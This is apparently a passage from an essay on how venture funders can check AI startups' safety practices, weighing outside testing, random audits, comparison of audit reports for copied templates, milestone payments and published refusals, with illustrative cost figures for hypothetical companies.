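**Outside testing** examines the product itself. At the $150,000 assumed earlier, a test would cost 0.9% of Tern's $17 million round. Testing all five companies a fund investigates for each deal would cost $750,000, so it makes sense to test only those about to receive an offer. The fund should choose and pay the tester, because a tester paid by the startup has a reason to be lenient, like an audit firm that depends on a software company for its customers. The tester also needs new messages each time, because a startup that knows the questions can train its agent to answer them. The German angel investors' preference for measured environmental contributions is some evidence that funders value such results.

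**Random audits** are cheaper because most companies never face one. They deter cheating if:

chance of an audit × chance that it finds the problem × loss if caught > money saved by cheating

Suppose Wren could save $900,000 by inventing its test records, but would lose $6 million if an auditor caught it. If audits detect the fraud three times out of four, the fund must audit more than 20% of its companies to make cheating unprofitable on average. At $30,000 per audit, checking five of 20 companies would cost $150,000, compared with $600,000 for all 20. But the fund needs a contract that lets it inspect records at short notice, and a penalty it is willing to impose. An investor who already owns part of Wren may not want to take $6 million away from it.

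Auditors can also compare files, as the accountants' association chose to do in response to the problems with SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that the reviewers who inspect audit firms may now select several reports, often about five, when they see warning signs such as implausibly fast audits. If the risk assessments, sample sizes or tests are identical across the reports, the reviewers will likely conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its work.

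A copied report can look normal until someone compares it with another copy. If 60% of a firm's reports come from one template, a random sample of five has a 91% chance of including at least two of them. At 30%, the chance falls to 47%. Venture firms could compare a sample of the safety policies in their own files in an afternoon. This method only catches copying, though, and an AI model can reword a template for every customer in minutes. Reviewers will therefore need to check the underlying evidence, such as dated test logs, as well as the text.

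**Releasing money at milestones** gives a funder power after the first payment, when conduct matters most. It also risks disputes and cash shortages. SoftBank's conditional payment to OpenAI accompanied a change in the company, but not in its safety. Milestones can also become box-ticking. If Tern gets its $7 million for "adopting a testing policy", it will adopt one without necessarily fixing its agent. It would have to fix the agent if the milestone were passing the emergency-message test.

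If funders published their refusals, outsiders could better judge whether screening ever affects a decision. Counting refusals takes almost no work, but naming the rejected projects could damage startups that later fixed their problems and could discourage others from applying. Publishing only yearly totals avoids both problems, though very low totals could still discourage other funders from screening, as the German angels' reaction to their peers' portfolios suggests. Refusals alone also understate the effect of a review like Stanford's, which changed some projects in its first year without refusing any. A funder should therefore publish how many projects it questioned, changed, delayed and refused.
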